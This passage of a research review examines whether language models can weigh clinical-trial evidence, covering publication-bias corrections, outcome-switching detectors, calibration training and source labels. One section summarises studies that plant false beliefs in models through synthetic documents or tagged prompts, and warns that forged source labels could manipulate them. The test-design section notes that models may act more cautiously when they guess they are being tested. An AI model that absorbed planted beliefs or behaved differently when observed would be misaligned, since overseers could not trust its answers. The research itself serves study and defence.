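| P value from Egger's test | 0.018 | 0.006 |

The human reviewers' meta-analysis showed no clear difference in persuasiveness, while the system's showed an advantage for language models, and neither interval contains the other's estimate. Taherinezhad and colleagues still describe the pooled effects as similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier research. They attribute most of the discrepancy to the search. Extraction probably contributed too, since the seven effect sizes that appeared in both correlated at only 0.69.

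Both Egger's tests showed larger effects in the smaller studies. The system can therefore run the test, but the human reviewers also had to interpret the result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the funnel plot looked mostly symmetrical apart from one small study with a large effect. The reviewers thought that study's personalised messages probably explained its effect, and concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. To reach that conclusion, a model would have to connect a point on the plot with what the study did. Taherinezhad and colleagues didn't score their system on this, and no one appears to have published a test of whether models interpret funnel plots correctly.

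### Deciding what a correction means

The human reviewers also relied on trim and fill, which had added no studies. Several recent meta-analyses likewise have a significant Egger's test but no studies added by trim and fill. One is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of collaboration between people and AI, updated as new papers appear. In its October 2026 run, smaller experiments reported larger gains for people who worked with AI (p < 0.001), but trim and fill added no studies, "so the adjusted estimate equals the main estimate".

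Trim and fill may find no missing studies even when the PET estimate, which comes from the regression line behind Egger's test, is lower than the pooled effect. The PET estimate is lower whenever smaller studies report larger effects. A model that told users there was no publication bias because trim and fill found no missing studies would be choosing the more reassuring of two results. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) also judged that the asymmetry didn't threaten its conclusions, partly on the basis of the fail-safe N. This is the number of unpublished studies with an average effect of zero that would make the result non-significant, and for one outcome it was 4,583. But if journals reject the least favourable results, the missing studies may average less than zero, and fewer of them would make the result non-significant.

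Analysts can average over several correction methods instead of picking one. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, averages over six selection rules and PET-PEESE, giving more weight to the versions that fit the studies better. Its Bayes factor for publication bias was 0.36, or −4.4 decibans, which lowers a 50% suspicion of bias to about 27%. The estimated benefit was 0.50 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72, so the size of the benefit is still quite uncertain. Averaging can't help if every method in the set makes the same mistake, for example by treating a real difference between small and large studies as bias.

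For the flu drug, a suitably cautious answer would give the pooled effect of 0.135, state that reasonable corrections reduce it to between 0.10 and zero, and explain that three trials can't show which correction is right. Lin and Yeh's system searches its own drafts for 12 patterns of overclaiming, but they haven't measured how many overclaims it catches.

An experimenter could test this judgement by giving a model the 71 published antidepressant comparisons and seeing whether it adopts PET's estimate of 0.03. The model may have memorised the antidepressant literature, so simulated studies would be safer. Half of the simulations could leave out null results, and the other half could include every study but give the small ones larger true effects. The funnel plots might look identical, so the model would also need descriptions of the patients and treatments. If it still applied the same correction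 to both halves, it would be using a formula without checking whether it suits the data.

### Looking for the missing trials

A registry can help show whether a correction is plausible. If the flu drug does nothing, an honestly reported trial has a 1 in 40 chance of a significant result favouring the drug. Three such results would typically take about 120 trials, so selective publication alone could explain them only if about 117 trials had gone unpublished. A reviewer who found no sign of those trials in the registries would have good reason to doubt PET's estimate of zero, at least if companies must register their trials.

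Now suppose the registry lists one more completed trial, with 1,600 patients and no publication. If the sponsor has posted a result of zero, the reviewer can include it, and the pooled effect falls from 0.135 to 0.07. Without the result, the reviewer can still use the trial's size to calculate that its effect would have to be below about −0.02 to make the pooled effect non-significant. Published results alone can't provide this information. *External anchors* points out that they may show which results are more likely to appear, but not what share of all trials is missing.

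Much of this search is ordinary database work. Models could help match registered trials with papers that don't give a registration number. Researchers have mostly tested models on switched outcomes, and there seem to be no published scores for how well they find trials that are missing entirely.

### Finding switched outcomes

Switching outcomes could produce the three flu results with far fewer missing trials. If investigators measure 20 independent outcomes in a trial of a useless drug, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant in the drug's favour. If they always present that outcome as the main result, about eight trials would be enough to produce three positive ones.

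Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, tested whether models could detect changes to a trial's outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov by comparing the last version of each registration before the trial began with the latest version, which included results. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each described every outcome by features such as the measuring instrument, cutoff and time point, and the researchers used the answer that at least two models gave. In 150 trials, people found that 203 of 1,032 planned outcomes had disappeared and 431 new ones had been added. The models caught 96% of the missing outcomes, 98% of the added ones, and every change in an outcome's priority, for example from secondary to primary.

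The models also detected changes in definition with a sensitivity of 0.97, and 95% of the changes they flagged were correct. A program that flagged every outcome would have been right 84% of the time, because 689 of the 821 matched outcomes had changed. The published figures imply that the models wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the unchanged outcomes. The human raters could also see one model's answers as they worked, which may have increased agreement.

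Most of these changes were probably harmless. In the most common kind, investigators filled in a detail missing from the original registration, such as whether they would analyse an outcome as a number or a category. Ying and colleagues stress that their system can't judge whether a change is important or justified. Investigators may change an outcome before anyone has seen the data, but the system doesn't consider timing. RoB 2 asks reviewers whether investigators made their plan before seeing the results, so someone still has to check this.

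Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues, in *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, ran a similar check with GPT-4o on 27,227 drug trials. The model found a meaningful change to the primary outcomes in 40.7% of them, including 47.7% of trials with industry funding and 32.9% of the others. On 100 human-labelled trials, however, its F1 score was only 0.67 for modified outcomes, the most common change, compared with 0.88 for added outcomes and 0.81 for removed ones. An F1 of 0.67 could mean that a third of the flags are wrong and that the model misses a third of the real changes. The errors would then roughly cancel in the total, but a reviewer couldn't rely on the flag for any one trial.

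Both groups compared one version of a registry entry with another. A reader also needs to know whether the journal article matches the registration. This is harder to check because an article may describe an outcome partly in the methods and partly in a table. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested one step of this check, deciding whether a planned outcome and a reported one are the same. The best small open-weight model reached an F1 of 0.75, and a vote among three models reached 0.78. Ying and colleagues' system correctly matched 99% of outcomes, but it used larger models and the registry's standard fields.

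*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for the whole comparison between a study's registration and its paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or primary outcome. Search software finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model judges whether they agree. The user can click through to each quotation. In the paper's invented example of a diabetes trial, the investigators planned to measure the average change in blood sugar but reported the share of patients who got below a threshold. RegCheck flags this as a deviation. When it can't find a planned secondary outcome in the paper, it returns "insufficient evidence" rather than reporting that the outcome was dropped, since the result may be in a supplement.

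Cummins and colleagues say the tool has caught changes that members of their own team missed, but they haven't yet published accuracy figures. They plan to measure whether it agrees with human raters as closely as the raters agree with one another. Even an imperfect tool could be useful, because people rarely make the comparison. In a survey they cite, only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

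## Can training teach a model how much weight evidence deserves?

Software can flag that a trial's investigators switched their main outcome, but a language model must still judge how much to lower its confidence. Developers have tried to teach this judgement by rewarding models for accurate probabilities and by labelling text with its source or reliability. Rewarding accurate probabilities has worked well with biological experiments, but no one seems to have tried it with biased studies. Labels can change what a model treats as true, but they can also teach it to rely on the label more than the evidence.

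### Predicting a hidden result

In October 2026 Igoe and colleagues at Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, released a benchmark called EDB-Bio. Each question presents a hypothesis that a real experiment tested, such as that the drug belumosudil reduces the activity of a gene called SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The researchers give the model up to 16 results from other experiments, but nothing from that one, and ask for the probability that the hypothesis is true. In part of the test, they reveal the results one at a time and ask for a new probability after each.

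The belumosudil question came with seven results. In two of them, the same drug had made the gene more active in other cancer cells, and the other five were inconclusive. One of the researchers' trained models gave the hypothesis a 20% probability. This was a fairly good answer, because the drug had increased the gene's activity in the hidden experiment and the hypothesis was therefore false.

The questions are about how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each of these three fields has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, and about half of the hypotheses are true.

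### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a model's evidence justifies a probability of 70%. Its expected score depends on what it states:

- Stating 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
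- Stating 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

Any answer other than 70% has an expected score above 0.21. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. If the penalty were the error itself rather than its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so a model would learn to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule is useful here because the trainer needs to know only the outcome of each question, not the right probability for it. Over many questions, the model scores best by giving each piece of evidence the weight it deserves.

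Igoe and colleagues used such rules to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and called the resulting models Ibis0. Two versions write their probability as text, one of them after reasoning. In training, each answer earned a reward of 1 minus the squared error. For a third version, the classifier, the researchers replaced the part of the model that produces words with one that produces a single number. They trained this version with cross-entropy, another strictly proper rule.

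### What the training improved

The table compares these models with the original Qwen3 and with two leading models that the researchers tested in July 2026. AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between a stated probability and how often hypotheses given that probability were true.

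| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.239 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.033 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.066 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than a constant 50% forecast would get. Their probabilities were mostly too low, partly because the researchers selected the questions so that half of the hypotheses would be true, while only about 9% of the measurements in the original drug data are significant. A model that started from 9% instead of 50% would be 10 decibans too low on every question, even if it weighed the evidence perfectly. Telling the models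 to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but worsened their ranking.

Igoe and colleagues also corrected each model's probabilities afterwards, using a simple curve fitted to questions with known answers. This improved Claude Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 and the classifier's from 0.177 to 0.171. About 70% of the gap between the two models therefore came from the scale of Claude's probabilities, which a correction can fix if outcomes from the same field are available. The rest comes from the classifier's better ranking.

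Some of the test answers had appeared in the training data as evidence for other questions. This affected 53% of the genetics questions, 10% of those on gene dependency and under 1% of those on drugs. Removing them changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005, so memorisation can't explain much of the improvement.

### Are the updates the right size?

A Brier score depends on a model's starting belief as well as on how it treats the evidence. To isolate the evidence, Igoe and colleagues grouped a model's updates (its changes in log-odds after each new result) by size. They then checked how often the hypotheses in each group turned out to be true, comparing updates that began from similar beliefs. The slope β summarises the relationship:

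β = change in the actual log-odds / change in the model's log-odds

A β of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a β below 1 means they are too large. The original Qwen3, answering without reasoning, had a β of 0.13, so when it raised the odds tenfold, the outcomes justified raising them only about 1.35-fold. Training raised β to 0.89, at which a tenfold increase should be about 7.8-fold. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had β values between these two, so their updates were also too large.

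Part of this improvement may not reflect better judgement. Models that write their probabilities can give slightly different answers to the same question, and the calculation counts this random variation as a response to evidence, which lowers β. If training made the answers steadier, β would rise even if the model weighed evidence no better. The calculation also leaves out updates of exactly zero, which excludes 68% of cases for the version of Ibis0 with a β of 0.89. Keeping the same answer is often right, because most of the drug results were inconclusive, but β can't show whether it was right in those cases.

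The classifier made the best forecasts but had a β of only 0.41. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so random variation can't explain the low β. Training scored the classifier on its probability after a set of results, not on the size of each step, and errors in the steps can partly cancel. Suppose three results are worth +4, −4 and +2 decibans, and a model that overreacts moves by +10, −10 and +5. Two of its steps are each wrong by 6 decibans, but its final answer is wrong by only 3. Starting from 50%, it reaches 76% when it should reach 61%.

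The classifier also relied on what it had learned before seeing a question's evidence. On genetics questions, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% without seeing any evidence. And it combined evidence inconsistently. When it saw a supporting result together with a matching opposing result, its update differed from the sum of its two separate updates by an average of 4.2 decibans, compared with 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could therefore forecast trial results well and still give one trial far too much weight, so an overall score can't show whether it discounts evidence correctly.

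### What carries over to a new field

Igoe and colleagues also trained classifiers on two of the fields and tested them on the third. The table compares these classifiers' Brier scores with those of the classifier trained on all three.

| Test field | Trained on all three fields | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.206 | 0.254 |
| Gene dependency | 0.171 | 0.234 |
| Genetic associations | 0.154 | 0.299 |

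The classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration on the unfamiliar field, but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. They had learned roughly how high their probabilities should be, but not which evidence mattered. The researchers acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every field were true. Training on cell experiments would probably not teach a model to judge clinical trials.

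### Training a model to discount biased studies

The evidence in EDB-Bio varies in statistical strength and relevance. The prompt labels each result's relevance, for example as coming from the same drug in a different cell line. The benchmark doesn't vary the risk of bias or the funder, and Igoe and colleagues haven't yet applied their method to conflicts of interest.

Anyone who extends the training to funding will have to choose the outcomes carefully. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for predicting whether the next published trial of a drug was positive. Because industry-sponsored studies have favourable results more often than others, the model would learn to raise its probability when the manufacturer funded the trial. A proper scoring rule would reward this because it makes forecasts of published results more accurate. To learn to discount sponsored results, the model would need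 outcomes that the sponsor couldn't influence, such as large independent replications. There are far fewer of these than the 96,000 training questions in EDB-Bio.

Simulated trials could supply more examples, because the experimenter would know both the truth and the amount of bias. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that models trained to copy the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner came close to updating correctly, while models trained only on the true answers fell short. In the earlier flu drug example, an ideal reasoner would answer 80% after a positive result from an unbiased trial and 47% after one from a biased trial. The true answer is only that the drug works or doesn't, which gives a model much less information about how much to discount the biased trial. But a model trained to copy the ideal reasoner would learn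 whatever amount of bias the experimenter had assumed, and for real sponsors that amount is disputed.

### Linking knowledge to its source

A model that answers from memory can't discount an industry trial unless it can identify that trial as the source of its answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to preserve the link between an answer and its source. They inserted an identifier into the text of each of 100,000 short documents about fictional people. They then used half of the documents to train TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to answer questions and cite the right identifier.

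On questions about the other half, the model's first citation was correct for 47.3% of the answers it got right. The identifier's placement made a large difference. Putting it once at the start or end of a document worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked, but lengthened the training text by about 80%. A method that added less text was to put the identifier at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

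Each fact appeared in only one document, whereas hundreds of articles may repeat the claim that a drug works. The training also taught the model to name a source but not to judge it. A citation would still help if software could look up the trial's funder or check for a retraction. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a more recent system that tags each answer with the dataset the knowledge came from. Answers based on two different trials in the same collection of papers would therefore get the same tag.

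Other developers add source information to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, then left the addresses out for the last part of training so the model could work without them. This made training up to 33% faster. Putting a suitable address in the prompt also improved some answers and reduced harmful ones. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with web addresses or detailed quality scores needed 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to match a model trained normally on 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference, and combining addresses with quality scores gave no further benefit.

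These models learn what kind of text tends to follow a web address, which isn't the same as learning whether the text is true. An address on a drug company's website helps a model predict favourable wording, but training rewards that prediction equally whether or not the drug works.

Training with these labels may also make a model worse at interpreting short texts that lack them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with metadata were worse than models trained without it at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, but about as good with longer prompts. If the same holds for real documents, a model that always saw funding labels in training might be worse at noticing signs of sponsorship in a short, unlabelled abstract.

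### Learning which labels to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that ordinary training can teach a model to believe one source more than another. They invented code names for famous people, wrote definitions such as "xyz Cleopatra", and put one of two random strings in front of each definition as a source tag. The training data also included questions and answers that referred to the people by their code names. Definitions always agreed with those answers if they had one tag and never did if they had the other.

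The researchers then trained the model, Pythia 2.8B, on new definitions without any questions. All the definitions were correct, so the tags were the only clue to which ones to believe. The model later answered questions better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. When the researchers asked directly who a code name stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. It may have learned mainly to discount definitions with the unreliable tag.

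Retrieval systems can label sources by reliability. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) introduced credibility-aware generation, in which the system gives each retrieved document a credibility level and training teaches the model to take that level into account. For each question, a successor, *ReliableRAG* (2026), adds three documents that support the same wrong answer. In its ideal setting, documents from Wikipedia receive a credibility score of 10 and the planted documents receive 1. In a more realistic setting, another model assigns the scores.

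The ideal setting shows how well a system could do with perfect labels. But planted falsehoods never have high scores there, so a system could succeed by accepting whatever scores highest. Clinical research is harder because a badly flawed trial can appear in a prestigious journal, and a trial funded by a manufacturer can be excellent.

A simpler method, which needs no training, is to multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* on a collection of 120 health documents, and it raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%. They assumed that the documents' metadata would reveal which sources had low credibility. In the earlier fact-checking experiment with real news outlets, including reliability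 ratings in the ranking made the answers less accurate.

### When the label replaces the evidence

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were each correct for 95% of the people. The model tended to give more weight to a false definition with the reliable tag than to a true definition with the unreliable one, even though its training included several answers about each person that contradicted the false definition. A tag that is right 95% of the time deserves considerable weight, about 12.8 decibans, but those answers should have outweighed it. When the tags were right only half the time, the model ignored them and relied on the answers. A medical model could similarly learn to accept a flawed trial because most trials from the same journal are sound.

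In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. The researchers warn that common misunderstandings could therefore mislead a model by making the sources that repeat them look trustworthy. Publication bias could have the same effect. If most published trials of a useless drug are positive, a journal that publishes them will agree with the literature, while a registry that reports the null results will seem unreliable.

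Warning labels can also fail. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on false documents that carried a notice saying they were synthetic and meant to instill false beliefs. The notice made the training less effective, but the models still believed the claims more than they had before it. They easily spotted the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. This suggests that adding retraction notices to papers in the training data might not stop a model from absorbing the retracted findings.

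Training can make a model defer very strongly to a label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) studied models trained to accept statements placed inside a "facts" tag. The researchers put 80 false statements in the tag and argued against each one in four conversations. After two rebuttals, the original model still held to the false statement in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% to 55% for the trained models. In the trained models, an internal signal that normally marks a statement as false almost disappeared when the statement was inside the tag. Even without the tag, the signal was weaker than in the original model, so the training seems to have made the models less critical in general.

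The more a model defers to source labels, the more someone can gain by forging one. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that read images as well as text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and warns that someone could use a brand's identity to make false content seem credible or to suppress true content. It compared the models with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which it describes as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A developer who trained a model to follow such ratings would teach it the raters' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

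Labels that record facts about a study, such as who funded it and whether the patients knew which treatment they were getting, would carry less of this risk than labels that rate its credibility. The manufacturer's funding is a reason to discount a positive trial of the flu drug but not a null one, and a single credibility score can't reflect that difference.

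## How can one measure whether a study's origin changes a model's answer by the right amount?

To find out whether a language model uses a particular fact about a study, a tester can show it an abstract of a drug trial, ask how likely it is that the drug works, and repeat the question in a new conversation with only that fact changed. The change in the model's answer is easy to measure, but it is harder to say how large it should be, because the data on how much each flaw distorts a trial's results are patchy and partly contradictory.

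### Varying funding, conduct and registration

In the flu drug abstract, the tester would keep the sentence reporting the result and vary three other facts:

- **Funding:** the drug's manufacturer, a rival manufacturer or a public agency paid for the trial.
- **Conduct:** the patients knew which treatment they were taking, or they didn't.
- **Registration:** the investigators registered the trial before it began, or never did.

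Adding a second set of abstracts with a null result brings the total to 24 versions. These cover every combination of the facts being varied, which statisticians call a factorial design. The tester can then separate the effect of the sponsor from the effect of the methods, even though sponsor and methods are often correlated in real trials.

Suppose the model gives the drug an 80% chance of working when the patients didn't know which treatment they were getting, and 72% when they did. In decibans, the log-odds are 10 × log₁₀(0.80/0.20) = 6.0 and 10 × log₁₀(0.72/0.28) = 4.1, so the model has discounted the trial by 1.9 decibans. If the right discount is 6.6 decibans, as in the earlier example where bias turned a fifth of would-be negative analyses positive, the model should have answered 47% and has applied 29% of the discount.

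The design needs versions with two problems because the discount for both together isn't the sum of the separate discounts. In the table, the sponsor's influence turns positive 10% of analyses that would have been negative (*u* = 0.1), and poor conduct turns 20% of them positive. If the two act independently, *u* for a trial with both is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

| Problem with the trial | *u* | Right discount for a positive result (decibans) | Right answer |
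|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Sponsor's influence | 0.10 | 4.5 | 59% |
| Poor conduct | 0.20 | 6.6 | 47% |
| Both | 0.28 | 7.7 | 40% |

A model that added the two separate discounts would take off 11.1 decibans, which is 3.4 too many. For a null result, the right discount is zero in every row.

Small discounts can disappear when a model rounds its answers. Igoe and colleagues found that, across 13,056 answers, each model that wrote its probabilities as text used fewer than 100 different values. If a model answers in steps of five percentage points, the smallest discount it can express is 1.2 decibans starting from 80% and 3.2 starting from 95%, so the tester should choose trials that leave the answer well short of certainty. The position of the funding statement may also matter, because one of the models that Igoe and colleagues trained gave evidence about 1.0 deciban more weight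 when it came first. The tester should therefore put the statement at the start of some abstracts and at the end of others.

One abstract isn't enough to measure a model's average discount. If the model's answers to the same version typically vary by 1.5 decibans, testing it on 50 invented trials would give the average to within about 0.6 decibans.

### Ruling out other explanations

A model might guess the purpose of the test, as Kesselheim's internists could, and show more caution than it would with an ordinary user. The tester should therefore use one version of the study per conversation, ask only whether the drug works, and place the disclosure among routine details such as the name of the ethics committee. In some conversations, the tester should change only a routine detail. Any consistent shift in those answers shows how much the model reacts to irrelevant changes. If the model reasons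 in writing, the tester can also check whether it discounts the study more when it mentions being tested.

If the test uses real papers, a model may have learned in training how the drug turned out. Invented drugs and trials avoid this. The tester can check for it by asking about each drug without showing the abstract. If the model gives an unknown drug a 90% chance of working, it has either recognised something or started from a strange assumption.

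The hardest model to catch is one that marks down every industry study alike, since its average discount could be exactly right. The tester can plot the model's discounts against the justified ones and fit a line:

model's discount = *a* + *b* × justified discount

A perfect model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A model that always applies 29% of the right discount has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.29, while one that takes 3 decibans off every industry trial has *a* = 3 and *b* = 0. Null results from the manufacturer's own trials, and trials in which a company only donated the pills, are especially useful here because they should get no discount.

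### Comparing flawed and sound trials

The justified discounts in the table depend on assumed values of *u*. Meta-epidemiology tries to measure the distortion using data from real trials. Researchers look for meta-analyses that contain both flawed and sound trials of the same treatment, and compare the flawed trials' results with those of the sound trials.

Researchers usually work with odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 means the treatment helped. If unblinded trials of a drug have an average odds ratio of 0.73 and blinded trials 0.80, the ratio of odds ratios (ROR) is 0.73/0.80 = 0.91, and the drug looks 9% better in the unblinded trials. They calculate an ROR within each meta-analysis, so that they never compare different treatments, and then average over many meta-analyses.

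*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) examined this association in 2,443 trials. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 41 meta-epidemiological studies. The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), examined blinding in 1,153 trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) examined registration in 322 trials.

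| Problem with the trial | Source | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence inadequate or unclear | Savović and colleagues | 0.91 (0.86–0.98) |
| Random sequence inadequate | Wang, Parpia and colleagues | 0.94 (0.90–0.97) |
| Allocation not concealed or unclear | Savović and colleagues | 0.92 (0.86–0.98) |
| Allocation not concealed | Wang, Parpia and colleagues | 0.92 (0.88–0.97) |
| Blinding inadequate or unclear | Savović and colleagues | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) |
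| Patients not blinded, patient-reported outcome | Wang, Parpia and colleagues | 0.36 (0.28–0.48) |
| Patients not blinded, patient-reported outcome | Moustgaard and colleagues | 0.91 (0.61–1.34) |
| Assessors not blinded, subjective outcome | Wang, Parpia and colleagues | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| Assessors not blinded, subjective outcome | Moustgaard and colleagues | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |
| Not registered before the trial began | Dechartres and colleagues | 0.81 (0.65–1.02) |

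An ROR describes the size of an effect, so the tester has to convert it into a discount. If the flu trial had 550 patients and about half were still ill after a week, the standard error of its log odds ratio would be about 0.17. An ROR of 0.91 shifts the log odds ratio by 0.094, or 0.55 standard errors. That raises the chance of a positive result from 80% to 92% if the drug works, and from 5% to 14% if it doesn't. The Bayes factor falls from 16 to 6.7, a discount of 3.8 decibans. By this standard, the model that took off 1.9 decibans applied half of the right discount, not 29%.

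The same bias would justify a discount of 7.7 decibans in a trial with four times as many patients, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. This assumes that large trials are as biased as small ones, which may overstate the bias in large trials.

The estimates for randomisation mostly reflect trials that didn't report their method. Savović and colleagues combined trials at high and unclear risk, and for the random sequence, only 74 were at high risk and 1,226 were unclear. Their estimate of 0.91 therefore applies better to abstracts that don't describe the method than to trials that clearly got it wrong. Adjusting for the other flaws they had measured moved the estimate to 0.95 (0.89 to 1.03), so a tester who applied a separate discount for each flaw would count some of the bias twice.

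### Why the estimates for blinding disagree

Moustgaard and colleagues expected to find that unblinded trials exaggerate benefits, but on average they found no difference. They took more care than most earlier researchers, distinguishing between blinding of patients, staff and assessors, separating outcomes by who reported them, and writing to some trial authors when the papers were unclear. Their results also ran against the usual theory that blinding matters more when an outcome requires more judgement. The ROR for unblinded assessors was 0.94 when an outcome required little judgement and 1.10 when it required a lot, though the intervals overlapped widely.

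Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may have missed its effect. The comparison for patient-reported outcomes used only 18 meta-analyses, and patients were blind to their treatment in just 33 of the 132 trials. Its interval is so wide that the right discount for the 550-patient flu trial could be anywhere from none to almost all of the 12 decibans. Trials with and without blinding also differ in other ways, but Moustgaard and colleagues point out that sloppier methods in the unblinded trials should have made blinding look more important. They recommend that investigators keep blinding until someone repeats the study.

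Wang, Parpia and colleagues' ROR of 0.36 would make a positive result from the unblinded flu trial worthless. Seven of the 41 studies in their review compared parts of the same trial with and without a possible flaw, and the 0.36 may come from such comparisons. They would be better evidence of cause because they remove most of the differences between trials. But few trials allow such comparisons, and the effect may not be the same size for a flu drug.

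The right discount also depends on the question. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of odds ratios of 0.68 for harms in trials where patients weren't blinded, so those trials made drugs look safer. A model that discounts such a trial's evidence of benefit should also be more cautious about its evidence that side effects are rare.

There is even less data on the flu trial's other flaws. Wang, Parpia and colleagues found, with low certainty, that trials with missing data may underestimate benefits, so it isn't clear whether a model should adjust for the dropouts in the drug's favour or against it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, reviewed 80 meta-epidemiological studies and found none that measured the effect of choosing among several outcome measures or analyses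 after seeing the results, so there is no estimate to use for the trial's switched outcomes.

### How much does the sponsor change the result?

Most studies of this kind find no effect of industry funding. Wang, Song and colleagues list three such studies for yes-or-no outcomes and one for continuous outcomes, and none found a significant association. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, reports an ROR of 1.01, but industry had funded 88% of the trials, which left few for comparison. By contrast, *Sponsorship Bias in Clinical Trials in the Dental Application of Probiotics* found effects 0.6 standard deviations larger in the trials at risk of sponsorship bias (95% interval 0.3 to 0.9).

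"Industry" may be the wrong category, because when two companies each run trials comparing their drugs, every trial counts as industry-funded and the opposite biases cancel out. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, by the economist Tamar Oostrom (2024), avoided this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. It found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of three others. In Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, Oostrom said that removing the sponsorship effect would cut the difference in efficacy between a sponsored drug and the others by about half.

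This is the best evidence so far that a sponsor's name should itself reduce the weight given to a trial, since the trials' observable characteristics didn't explain the difference, but it covers only antidepressants and antipsychotics. It is also why the factorial test should include a rival manufacturer. A model that distrusts companies in general would mark down a trial whether the rival's drug won or lost.

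Oostrom also found that publication bias explains an important part of the effect and that registering trials in advance may reduce it. If so, a good model should discount a result less for its funding when the abstract says the sponsor registered all its trials of the drug beforehand and published every one. Registration alone is a weaker reason to reduce the discount, because Dechartres and colleagues' ROR of 0.81 wasn't quite significant and they couldn't rule out that funding, trial size or other flaws explained it.

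### Experts, replications and registries as standards

Asking experts to set the discount for each trial would avoid relying on averages. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, tested this with 101 pairs of trials. For each type of flaw, they used a statistical model to find the trials in a meta-analysis with the highest and lowest estimated bias, then asked experts which was more biased. The experts called the two equally biased 68% of the time. When they chose one, they agreed with the statistical model in 79% of judgements about allocation concealment or blinding, but in only 59% about the random sequence and 56% about missing data. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The statistical model's estimates for single trials are also uncertain, so the experts weren't necessarily wrong when they disagreed with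 it, but neither method can reliably give the correct discount for an individual trial.

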